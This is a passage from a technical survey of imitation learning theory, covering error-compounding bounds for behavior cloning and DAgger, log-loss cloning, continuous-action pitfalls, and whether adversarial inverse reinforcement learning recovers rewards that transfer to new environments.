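By supervised learning theory, if the apprentice chooses from a finite class Π that contains the demonstrator's policy, ε is of order log|Π|/n after n recordings, where |Π| is the number of policies in Π. The gap is then of order H² log|Π|/n. Longer recordings don't reduce ε in general, because the steps within one recording depend on each other. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that both inequalities are tight in general. Ross and Bagnell, for example, had constructed a three-state task in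 which the gap does reach H²ε.

One remedy is to let the apprentice act and ask the demonstrator what it should have done. DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, trains on these answers, so its data include the states that the apprentice's mistakes lead to. Its gap is of order μH log|Π|/n, where μ is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. μ is small if a competent driver can correct any slip within a few seconds, but if one slip can ruin the whole run, μ can be as large as H, and DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's.

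### Good demonstrators are easier to copy

A classifier returns only one action per state, so it cannot reproduce a demonstrator that chooses at random between actions. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) proves a bound that covers this case. If the classifier's error is at most ε at every step and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the gap is at most 2√ε H²R_max. The theorem requires a finite set of actions, but not a linear reward or a reinforcement learning solver.

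The square root comes from splitting the states into two groups. For a threshold ε₁, a state is good if the demonstrator takes the apprentice's action there with probability at least 1−ε₁, and bad otherwise. The classifier errs with probability above ε₁ in each bad state, so if its overall error is ε, bad states make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of those the demonstrator visits. The apprentice loses at most ε₁H²R_max through the good states and (ε/ε₁)H²R_max through the bad ones. Setting ε₁ to √ε minimises the sum.

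Their second theorem replaces √ε with ε when the demonstrator is close to optimal. The gap is then at most 4εH³R_max + Δ, where Δ is how far the demonstrator's value falls short of the best possible. For example, an optimal driver might choose between two routes by tossing a coin. Any deterministic apprentice disagrees with this driver half the time but loses nothing, because both routes must be equally good.

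With 100 steps worth up to one point each, the first theorem guarantees a gap of at most 1 only if the classifier's error is below 2.5 in a billion. For an optimal demonstrator, the second allows 2.5 in ten million, a hundred times as much. The second bound has an extra factor of H, but when the demonstrator is optimal it is still the smaller of the two at any error rate below 1/(4H²), which is where both bounds start to guarantee something. For 100 steps that rate is one error in 40,000, so neither theorem helps much with an ordinary classifier.

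### Finite tasks, with and without known dynamics

Ross and Bagnell's example shows how large a performance gap a given error rate can cause, but not how many recordings a learner needs, and cloning does well on it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved limits that apply to every learner, for tasks with a finite number of states |S| and a deterministic demonstrator. If the learner has N recordings and doesn't know the transition probabilities, the smallest gap it can guarantee is of order |S|H²/N. Cloning achieves this, so in this setting no other way of using the recordings would remove the quadratic dependence on H.

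When the transition probabilities are known, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm Mimic-MD improves on cloning by a factor of at least √H. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below order |S|H/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) showed that Mimic-MD's gap is at most of order |S|H^{3/2}/N, and that the factor H^{3/2} is unavoidable with three or more states. Mistakes therefore still compound somewhat even when the apprentice knows the transition probabilities. If the unstated constants are 1, a gap of 10 on the 128 by 128 grid with 100 steps takes about 16 million recordings without the transition probabilities and 1.6 million with them.

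The demonstrator's quality matters here too. For three-state tasks with a reward only at the end, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose gap is of order 1/N regardless of the number of steps, provided the demonstrator is optimal.

An adversarial apprentice isn't given the transition probabilities but can learn about them by practising. Li and colleagues list two results for this setting by Xu and colleagues, expressing the gap ε as a fraction of the largest possible total reward. A 2023 algorithm needs about as few recordings as Mimic-MD, plus on the order of H|S|²|A|/ε² practice episodes, where |A| is the number of actions. For a 10% gap on the grid, that is about ten trillion episodes. TV-AIL, from 2022, needs on the order of |S|/ε² recordings, which is horizon-free, meaning it doesn't grow with H. Cloning needs H|S|/ε, which is more whenever H exceeds 1/ε, or ten steps for a 10% gap.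 But the proof for TV-AIL covers only a special class of finite tasks.

### Cloning without the horizon penalty

Foster and colleagues found that cloning can also avoid the quadratic penalty. Their apprentice minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded states and actions, instead of counting wrong actions. Developers already train language models this way to predict the next token. The log probabilities of the actions in a recording add up to the log probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimising the loss is maximum likelihood estimation on whole recordings.

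For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy belongs to Π, and a total reward between 0 and R, they proved that with probability at least 1−δ

performance gap ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The number of steps, H, doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals H, so the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². With a million candidate policies, 100 steps and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a gap of at most 10 points.

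The proof looks at whole runs:

1. Let ρ be the chance that, somewhere in a run of the demonstrator, the apprentice would have chosen a different action. The gap is at most Rρ, because the two earn the same in runs without a disagreement.
2. Up to their first disagreement, the apprentice and the demonstrator pass through the same states. So ρ is the same whether one measures it on the demonstrator's runs or on the apprentice's.
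3. ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs. This distance measures how much two distributions differ, and its square lies between 0 and 2.
4. Maximum likelihood makes the squared distance at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The classical argument bounds the error per step and multiplies by H to bound the chance of any error in a run, while the new argument bounds that chance directly.

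This is consistent with the limits for finite tasks, which allow the demonstrator to follow a different rule at every step. A policy for such a task consists of H separate tables, so log|Π| is proportional to H and the quadratic dependence returns. Avoiding that dependence requires a policy that shares parameters across steps, as a single neural network does. Almost all practical systems share parameters this way.

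Randomness in the demonstrator increases the number of recordings needed. The main term of the bound becomes √(σ² log|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its total reward. Since σ² can be as large as R², the number of recordings needed can again grow with H². Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in general, even one that queries the demonstrator during training. If no single action changes the demonstrator's expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, σ² is at most proportional to H, and so is the number of recordings needed.

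Questioning the demonstrator can still help for other reasons. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but its second action is easy to learn and corrects any mistake in the first. An apprentice with only recordings has to learn the complicated rule, while one using DAgger can get the first action wrong, ask the demonstrator what to do next, and match the demonstrator's reward after a handful of episodes.

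Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network policies for a simulated walker and for the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards so that the demonstrator's total stayed the same at every length. The gap between the demonstrator's reward and the clone's did not grow significantly with the number of steps. It grew in a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They think this was because longer sequences required a more complex policy, as the weights of the demonstrator's network suggested.

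### Continuous actions

The new bound is of little use for a robot whose actions are real numbers. If an apprentice's steering angle is wrong by a thousandth of a degree at every step, it disagrees with the demonstrator at every step, so ρ is 1 and the bound on the gap is no better than R. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difficulty is real and not just a weakness of the proof.

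Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which the apprentice's error when it acts is exponentially larger, as a function of H, than the error achievable on the demonstrator's data. The conditions look ideal for cloning, since the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially fast both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. The result holds for every learning method that uses only demonstrations and returns a smooth policy, possibly with added noise that doesn't depend on the state. This includes inverse reinforcement learning if the apprentice can't interact with the environment.

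The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that a learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Either demonstrator's policy would make the other system unstable. A policy that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well makes at least one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially.

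The result depends on these restrictions. Plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrator's runs are spread out enough, because the recordings then include responses to small deviations. More complicated policies can also help. On a simulated version of the hard system, cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and executing four or eight actions before observing the state again improved it further. If the system may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

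Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, and its gap stayed flat, so exponential growth is a worst case, not the usual outcome. Still, when actions are continuous, a low error on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that the apprentice will act well. Practice in the environment can help keep the gap from growing exponentially. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that an apprentice that knows the dynamics avoids this growth, provided that the true reward belongs to its reward class and the recordings are enough to estimate the demonstrator's value under every reward in that class.

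### A small class of rewards or a small class of policies

For general classes, the bounds for cloning and adversarial imitation now look similar. The table scales the total reward to at most 1 and leaves out constants and smaller terms. |R| is the number of rewards in the reward class.

| Method | Demonstrator | Recordings for a gap of ε | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | Deterministic | log\|Π\|/ε | None |
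| Log-loss cloning | Random | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | None |
| OPT-AIL | Either | log\|R\|/ε² | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' model-based method | Either | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² | Yes |

In Li and colleagues' second-order bound, σ_E² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward. They proved that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of recordings at least of order σ_E²/ε², so their bound can be improved by at most a factor of order log|R|. They start from the fact that a policy follows from a reward and a model of the environment. The recordings only have to identify the reward, because the learner can learn the model through practice. The theorem assumes that the chosen classes contain the true reward, the true transition probabilities and the optimal policy.

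If a robot learning to cross a city has a reward that depends on travel time, tolls and stop signs, and each of the three weights can take 100 values, there are a million possible rewards and log|R| is about 14. There are 3^10,000 policies that list one of three turns for each of 10,000 junctions, so log|Π| is about 11,000. Judged by this factor alone, learning with the reward class therefore takes about 1/800 as many demonstrations.

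The two variances differ, though. Foster and colleagues' σ² counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, so it is zero for a deterministic demonstrator. Li and colleagues' σ_E² also counts randomness in the surroundings, such as traffic. This randomness makes it harder for an adversarial apprentice to estimate how well the demonstrator does on average, whereas a cloned apprentice needs only to know which way the demonstrator turned. For a deterministic demonstrator in an unpredictable city, the number of recordings needed therefore grows as 1/ε for cloning and 1/ε² for the adversarial method. At a small enough ε, this difference outweighs the advantage of the smaller class.

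Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two approaches are even more closely related. They study inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of strength β, under which each reward r has exactly one soft-optimal policy π_r. For any recording,

(best achievable value under r) − (recording's reward under r) + luck = −β log(probability of the recorded actions under π_r).

Without the luck term, the left side is the loss that inverse reinforcement learning minimises, and the right side is β times the log loss of cloning. The luck term is the effect of random transitions, and it averages to zero over infinitely many recordings. It is always zero in a deterministic environment, so inverse reinforcement learning over a class of rewards gives the same answer there as maximum likelihood over the corresponding soft-optimal policies. Conversely, cloning over any class of policies with bounded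 log-probabilities is the same as inverse reinforcement learning with the rewards β log π(a|s), even in a random environment.

A small reward class therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed with or without adversarial training. Supervised learning restricted to the soft-optimal policies for those rewards would need about as few, but computing those policies requires the dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning has a computational advantage in random environments, because its optimisation problem stays convex for linear rewards, while the likelihood problem for supervised learning may not be convex.

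The equivalence also helps explain their fast rate. The relative entropy between the demonstrator's runs and the apprentice's falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of recordings, if the features are known, the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward in the class. With 64 features and 6,400 recordings, the relative entropy would be about 0.01 if the constant were 1. The theorem requires n to be large enough and different weights to produce different behaviour. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights substantially faster.

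Even when relative entropy falls at a 1/n rate, halving the guaranteed performance gap still takes about four times as many recordings. This is because a soft-optimal demonstrator acts at random, so Foster and colleagues' bound for random demonstrators applies, and that bound contains the square root of the distance between runs.

Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a few features explain the demonstrator's aims but its policy is hard to write down. Cloning is preferable when the policy follows a simple rule that no reward in the class would produce. For example, a driver who turns left at every third junction out of habit is easy to clone, but a reward for short journeys won't explain the habit.

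### When the class is wrong

If no policy in the class can agree with the demonstrator on more than 99% of steps, more data won't remove the remaining 1% error. For cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues' bound multiplies this error by RH, the maximum total reward times the number of steps. Over 100 steps worth one point each, the bound allows a loss of 100 points, which is the entire reward. Log-loss cloning avoids the factor H, but only under a stricter measure of misspecification that compares the probabilities of whole runs.

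Such comparisons can fail for reasons unrelated to reward. Suppose a road has two equally good lanes, the demonstrator always drives in the left one, and the reward class has no feature for lanes. Every soft-optimal policy in the class then picks each lane half the time, so over 100 steps it matches the demonstrator's lane choices with probability 2^−100. The relative entropy is at least 69 and the squared Hellinger distance is almost exactly 2, its maximum, so a likelihood-based bound guarantees nothing. Yet if the true reward also ignores lanes, the apprentice may have no performance gap.

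The earlier bound for an arbitrary reward class is still informative in this case, because it compares the two policies only under rewards in that class.

Maximum likelihood has a further weakness under misspecification. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for it contains the largest ratio of a run's probability under the demonstrator to its probability under the best model. One kind of run with almost no probability under the model can make this ratio very large, even if the demonstrator rarely produces it. Their fast-rate bound for inverse reinforcement learning depends on the relative entropy alone, which weights each run by how often it occurs.

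Cloning can also protect against missing reward features. If the feature list leaves out cyclists, the reward-class bound must include the resulting representation error, but a cloned policy that observes cyclists can still copy the demonstrator's habit of leaving them room.

### Many correct answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* applies the distinction to language models. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on example answers by maximum likelihood. The paper treats the question as the state and the entire answer as a single action, so errors don't compound over steps. A question can still have millions of correct answers, but the model needs to produce only one.

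Log-loss cloning works here if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class. But such a class has to describe how particular people write, including their choice of words and punctuation. The paper instead assumes a small class of rewards, each specifying which answers are correct. For an optimal demonstrator, this is a strictly weaker assumption. Any class of policies can be turned into a reward class of at most the same size by giving each policy a reward that counts an answer as correct if that policy might give it. The reverse fails, because a single reward with several correct answers allows infinitely many optimal policies.

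Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, A and B, and there are two candidate reward functions, one that rewards only A and one that rewards both. If only A is correct, every demonstration shows A, which is consistent with both reward functions. A maximum likelihood learner that may use any optimal policy for either one can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still answer B to every new question.

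Restricting the learner to one policy per reward doesn't solve this. Suppose one question has 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts answers 1 to 11, a false one accepts answers 11 to 20, and the demonstrator always gives answer 11. If each policy chooses uniformly among the answers its reward accepts, answer 11 has probability 1/11 under the true reward and 1/10 under the false one. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false reward, however many demonstrations there are, and nine of the ten answers that reward accepts are wrong.

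The paper's own method resembles Syed and Schapire's 2007 game, with each candidate reward in the role of a feature. For rewards that mark answers simply as right or wrong, and a demonstrator who is always right, it works as follows:

1. Give every reward a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the largest total weight among the rewards that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer and discard every reward that rejects it.
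4. Double the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer. Then go to the next question.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, but it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. The total weight starts at |R| and never rises, because the rewards discarded in step 3 weigh at least as much as the amount added in step 4. The true reward is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|. With a million rewards, that means at most 19 mistakes. A simple majority vote without the doubling can make nearly half a million mistakes on some classes of that size.

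To answer new questions, the learner picks one of its earlier sets of weights at random, as in a mixed policy. If the questions are independent draws from one distribution and the demonstrator is always right, its error rate after m demonstrations is at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m.

With a million candidate rewards and a 5% chance of failure, about 26,500 demonstrations are enough to guarantee an error rate of 1%. A softer version of the update handles demonstrators who are sometimes wrong, but the number of demonstrations then grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε in the worst case. Syed and Schapire's analysis, adapted to this setting, would already give the 1/ε² rate.

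The guarantee requires a finite reward class that contains the true reward, and a learner that can find the best answer among all possible ones. The method also stores a weight for every reward, which is infeasible for neural networks because a reward network with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32 billion) versions. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewards, but an error rate of 10% would still take about 3.5 trillion demonstrations. The paper leaves open whether a practical approximation could compete with ordinary fine-tuning.

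## Does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward that works elsewhere?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) can recover the true reward up to an added constant, but only if that reward depends on the state alone, every action has a deterministic outcome, and training reaches its exact optimum. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed the method for an apprentice that learns from demonstrations in one environment and then has to work in another. The earlier bounds on the performance gap don't cover this case because they hold only while the transition probabilities stay the same.

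### Why GAIL's discriminator is no use as a reward

Once the apprentice matches the demonstrator, GAIL's best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward is the same everywhere. An apprentice trained on this constant reward in a new environment would learn nothing about the task. The reward varies earlier in training, but it only corrects the apprentice as it behaves at that point.

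The reward weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection method likewise shrink to zero as the feature match improves. The classical theorems do not guarantee a correct reward.

### A discriminator with the policy built in

AIRL's discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, whereas D in GAIL is the probability that it came from the apprentice. It has a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

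The discriminator has to learn only the function f, because π(a|s), the apprentice's probability of taking action a in state s, is already known. The apprentice's reward is log D − log(1−D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the apprentice maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

Ideal training still ends with D = 0.5 everywhere, but f remains informative. D equals 0.5 only when exp(f) = π(a|s), and at the end of ideal training the apprentice's policy matches the demonstrator's, so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this logarithm is the advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state. Xu and colleagues use the same logarithm as the initial reward in CoPT-AIL, where it works well because the environment doesn't change.

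### Shaping on a two-lane road

The advantage can fail in a new environment because it is a shaped version of the true reward. Potential shaping adds a term to the reward r:

r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and the potential Φ is any function of the state. As with CoPT-AIL's initial reward, the added terms cancel over a run except for the one at the start, so shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

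Suppose a road has two lanes, and each step in the right lane is worth one point. Steering left or right determines the car's lane at the next step. With a discount of 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the soft-optimal driver steers right 71% of the time from either lane. The best achievable values, including the bonus, are 12.41 from the left lane and 13.41 from the right. Using these values as the potential gives the following rewards:

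| Lane and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane, steer left | 0 | −1.24 |
| Left lane, steer right | 0 | −0.34 |
| Right lane, steer left | 1 | −1.24 |
| Right lane, steer right | 1 | −0.34 |

The shaped rewards are the logarithms of the driver's action probabilities, 0.29 and 0.71. The rewards in both columns produce the same driver, but the shaped rewards are higher for turning the wheel to the right, wherever the car is.

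Now suppose a mechanic connects the steering backwards. An apprentice that trains on the shaped reward still steers right 71% of the time, which now takes it into the left lane. Starting from the left lane, it earns 2.6 points. With the true reward, it would learn to steer left and earn 6.4 points.

The shaped reward fails because its table was computed using the next state under the old dynamics. A shaping term that used the actual next state would still cancel after the dynamics changed. Fu and colleagues state a theorem that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics, but their proof considers only rewards that depend on the state and action. A reward that also depends on the next state can include shaping and still work under all dynamics.

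### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL therefore splits f into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward, and h accounts for the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot reward a movement of the wheel. After training, the designer discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

On the two-lane road, f must end up at −0.34 for steering right and −1.24 for steering left. From either lane, the values of f for the two actions differ only in the term γh(s′), so h must be 1 higher in the right lane than in the left. Steering right has the same f from both lanes, so g − h is the same in both. Therefore g is also 1 higher in the right lane, like the true reward. An apprentice that trains on g in the car with reversed steering learns to steer left.

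Fu and colleagues proved that this works in general under five conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does g.
- The demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward.
- Each action in each state leads to one certain next state.
- The environment is decomposable. Two states count as linked if some state can reach both in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.
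- Training reaches the optimal f.

Then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function V plus a constant. The argument has four steps:

1. At the optimum, f is the advantage. Because outcomes are certain, the advantage equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).
2. Setting this equal to the split and rearranging gives g(s) − r(s) − h(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].
3. The left side doesn't depend on the next state, so V − h has the same value in every state that s can reach in one step.
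4. The links extend this to all states. V − h is therefore constant, and the equation in step 2 then makes g − r constant too.

A delivery van that always alternates between a depot and a customer breaks the fourth condition. From the depot, the van can reach any customer in one step, which links the customers to each other, but there is no state from which it can reach both the depot and a customer in one step. Suppose we add 0.9 to the reward for each depot visit and subtract 1 from the reward for each customer visit. With a discount of 0.9, the bonus at the depot cancels the penalty at the next customer, so the change does not affect which routes are best, and the demonstrations fit either version of the reward. If a new rule lets the van wait at the depot, the altered reward could lead it to stay there.

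### The rebuilt maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random tasks with 16 states and four actions, where only state 0 had a reward. With a g that depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal when they changed the transition probabilities. A version in which g could also depend on the action learned a shaped advantage, and its policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

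They then tried two tasks with continuous states. In the first, a point in a maze had to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall, and in the test it had to go round the right side. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the test disabled and shrank its two front legs. They compared adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with the policy that GAIL had learned in the original environment and with GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that judges whole runs instead of single steps.

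Only AIRL with state-only rewards consistently reached the goal in the rebuilt maze. GAIL's policy scored −29.9, and the two versions of GAN-GCL scored −40.2 and −41.8. With action-dependent rewards, the apprentice tried to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

On the disabled ant, AIRL with state-only rewards scored 130.3. The ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. GAIL scored −58.8 and the two versions of GAN-GCL scored −43.4 and −44.8, and none of them moved the ant forwards. However, training directly on the true reward scored 315.5, so AIRL transferred successfully but achieved less than half of that score.

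In both continuous tasks, g was a linear function and only h was a neural network. The part of the reward that transferred was therefore a weighted sum of measurements, much like Abbeel and Ng's reward. Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the latest round and the previous 20. Without the older samples, the reward could stop penalizing the mistakes of earlier policies, which made it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch.

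Restricting g to the state also reduces performance when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with action-dependent rewards and 891.9 with state-only ones, compared with 1,811.2 for the demonstrator.

### How much demonstrations can reveal

Cao and colleagues proved that, for any policy that gives every action positive probability and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value function. Knowing the policy perfectly therefore still leaves one number in the reward undetermined for each state. On Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid with four actions, a reward has 65,536 entries. The policy determines 49,152 independent combinations of them and leaves 16,384 numbers free.

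Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can remove this freedom, because one number per state must then fit the probabilities of all the actions. Sometimes no state-only reward can do this. If a driver also dislikes sharp steering, for example, a state-only reward usually cannot reproduce the driver's action probabilities exactly. Someone who knew those probabilities perfectly could then tell that the assumption was wrong, provided the driver was soft-optimal.

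Random outcomes complicate AIRL's method of finding the reward. Suppose the two-lane road is slippery, and the car ends up in the intended lane only 90% of the time. For the discriminator to output 0.5 everywhere, f must depend on the action and not on the lane the car happens to reach. The split cannot represent such an f, because it can depend on the action only through the next state. The driver's action probabilities still determine the reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues describe f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

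They also stated a broader theorem, which does not rely on AIRL's split and allows random outcomes. Under this theorem, any state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's policy in a decomposable environment equals the true reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues objected that the conditions are unclear about the role of actions and, on some readings, too weak. Their counterexample is a decomposable environment with only one action, which can lead to any state. Because the agent has no choice, we can't learn anything about its reward by watching it.

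The proof has a gap when transitions are random. Two state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. This difference must be the same for every action, so the average potential of the next state cannot depend on the action. The proof concludes that all possible next states have the same potential, which follows only if transitions are deterministic.

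Cao and colleagues replace it with a condition that is necessary and sufficient. For every potential that isn't constant, there must be a state in which two actions lead to different average values of that potential. If each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states, decomposability is enough. The slippery road meets this requirement, with two actions and two possible lanes.

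### Replies to the critics

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) answered three criticisms from earlier papers: that AIRL imitates poorly, that its rewards transfer poorly and that its proof is unsatisfactory. It attributed the first two largely to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. AIRL imitated better with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus, than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh data. But the rewards it learned with SAC transferred badly.

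Their remedy is to learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy with SAC. They tested it on the original maze and ant transfers and on three new ones, including an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, the combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. This suggests that a weak optimiser in the new environment may explain part of the shortfall that Fu and colleagues found on the ant.

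Zhang and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the old environment, but their derivation assumes that the apprentice has an entropy bonus and the demonstrator maximises reward without one. Fu and colleagues assumed that both have the bonus, in which case the entropy terms cancel.

In reply to the third criticism, the same paper replaces decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1. Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient. They use random matrix theory to show that it holds with high probability when the transition probabilities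 are random and the number of states is large. They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from training.

But the environment with one action can also meet the rank condition, even though its demonstrations contain no information about the reward. The proof averages over the demonstrator's actions, which discards the comparison between actions that Cao and colleagues' condition requires. A high probability of meeting the rank condition is therefore no evidence that AIRL has found the right reward. The random matrices are also unlike most physical environments, where a car or robot can reach only a few nearby states in one step.

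### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the demonstrator in a second environment can identify the reward without assuming that it depends only on the state. The driver steers right 71% of the time in the normal two-lane car and left 71% of the time when the steering is reversed. A reward for turning the wheel to the right would explain only the first observation, so the driver must care about the lane. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that is pure shaping in both. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough.

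This result assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can fail badly with finite data. On the two-lane road, suppose that steering has no effect in one training environment and almost none in the other. The condition for identifying the reward barely holds, and a reward with the wrong sign, which favours the left lane, explains both demonstrators almost perfectly. An apprentice trained on that reward in a car whose steering works would choose the left lane 71% of the time.

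They therefore measure *how* different the two environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that are pure shaping there and leave no trace in its demonstrations. The two sets always share the constants, and an angle θ measures how far apart they are otherwise. Suppose that under the learned reward, each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most ε. The policy that is optimal for the learned reward then falls short under the true reward, in *any*, environment with the same states and actions, by at most

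Cε / sin²(θ/2),

where C depends on the task. This is a real bound for new environments, but C can be enormous. For two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, their formula makes the multiplier of ε larger than 10¹⁵ even at the most favourable angle. They note that this is a worst case. In their gridworld experiments, with wind from different directions in the two training environments, stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer, as the theorem suggests.

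With a single demonstrator, they obtain a bound only for environments close to the original. Part of that bound depends on how much the transition probabilities have changed, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part. In later work, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the results on identifying rewards to continuous states and actions.

The most recent work lets the learner choose the environment in which the demonstrator performs. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn. Once the reward estimate is reliable enough, the method picks the environment where a demonstration would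 most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. On the two-lane road, it would avoid cars whose steering barely works, because demonstrations in them would reveal little about the reward.

After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found for estimating reward weights, and it doesn't depend on the number of environments. For environments outside the available set, the bound includes an extra error term that more demonstrations cannot remove. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn equally transferable rewards.

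For these guarantees, Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is the assumption deep methods were meant to avoid. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a degree of randomness the learner knows, although they allow some error in the last assumption.

### The bound that AIRL lacks

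Like earlier methods, AIRL aims for good behaviour in the original environment, but it also aims to learn a reward that can be reused elsewhere. A guarantee for a new environment would need to bound the error in that reward. Suppose that g, after adding some constant, is within ε of the true reward in every state. Then, by the earlier argument for representation error, the best policy for g loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in any environment, compared with the best policy for the true reward. Imperfect training of the new policy would add to this loss.

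Fu and colleagues' theorem gives ε = 0 when all its conditions hold, but no value of ε for a finite number of recordings or an imperfectly trained network. They leave extending their definition of a transferable reward to approximate ones for future work. An accuracy of 50% in the original environment doesn't give a value of ε either, because the apprentice may have to use a corridor in the rebuilt maze that neither it nor the demonstrator visited during training. The value of g there depends on how the function extrapolates.

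## Can a method learn its features and keep the theorem?

A method can learn its features and keep the theorem, but the guarantee then covers only rewards that are linear in the learned features. The designer trains a network that turns each state into k numbers, freezes it, and applies the 2004 or 2007 algorithm to its outputs. If the outputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorems hold unchanged, because the proofs don't depend on where the features came from. The designer no longer has to specify the relevant features by hand, but some weighted sum of the network's outputs must still approximate the true reward closely. The error in this approximation, called the representation error ε_R, can add 2ε_R/(1−γ) to the performance gap.

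A network may respond only weakly to cyclists, whereas a hand-written feature list either includes them or leaves them out. Suppose the true reward drops by 0.5 when the car gets too close to a cyclist, but the network's outputs change by a distance of only 0.1. If the weight vector has length at most 1, no reward in the class can change by more than 0.1 between the two states, so every such reward is wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them. With a discount of 0.9, the bound must then allow for a loss of at least 4 points, compared with 5 if the network ignored cyclists. As with discriminators, weights five times as large would remove this error but make the rest of the bound five times as large.

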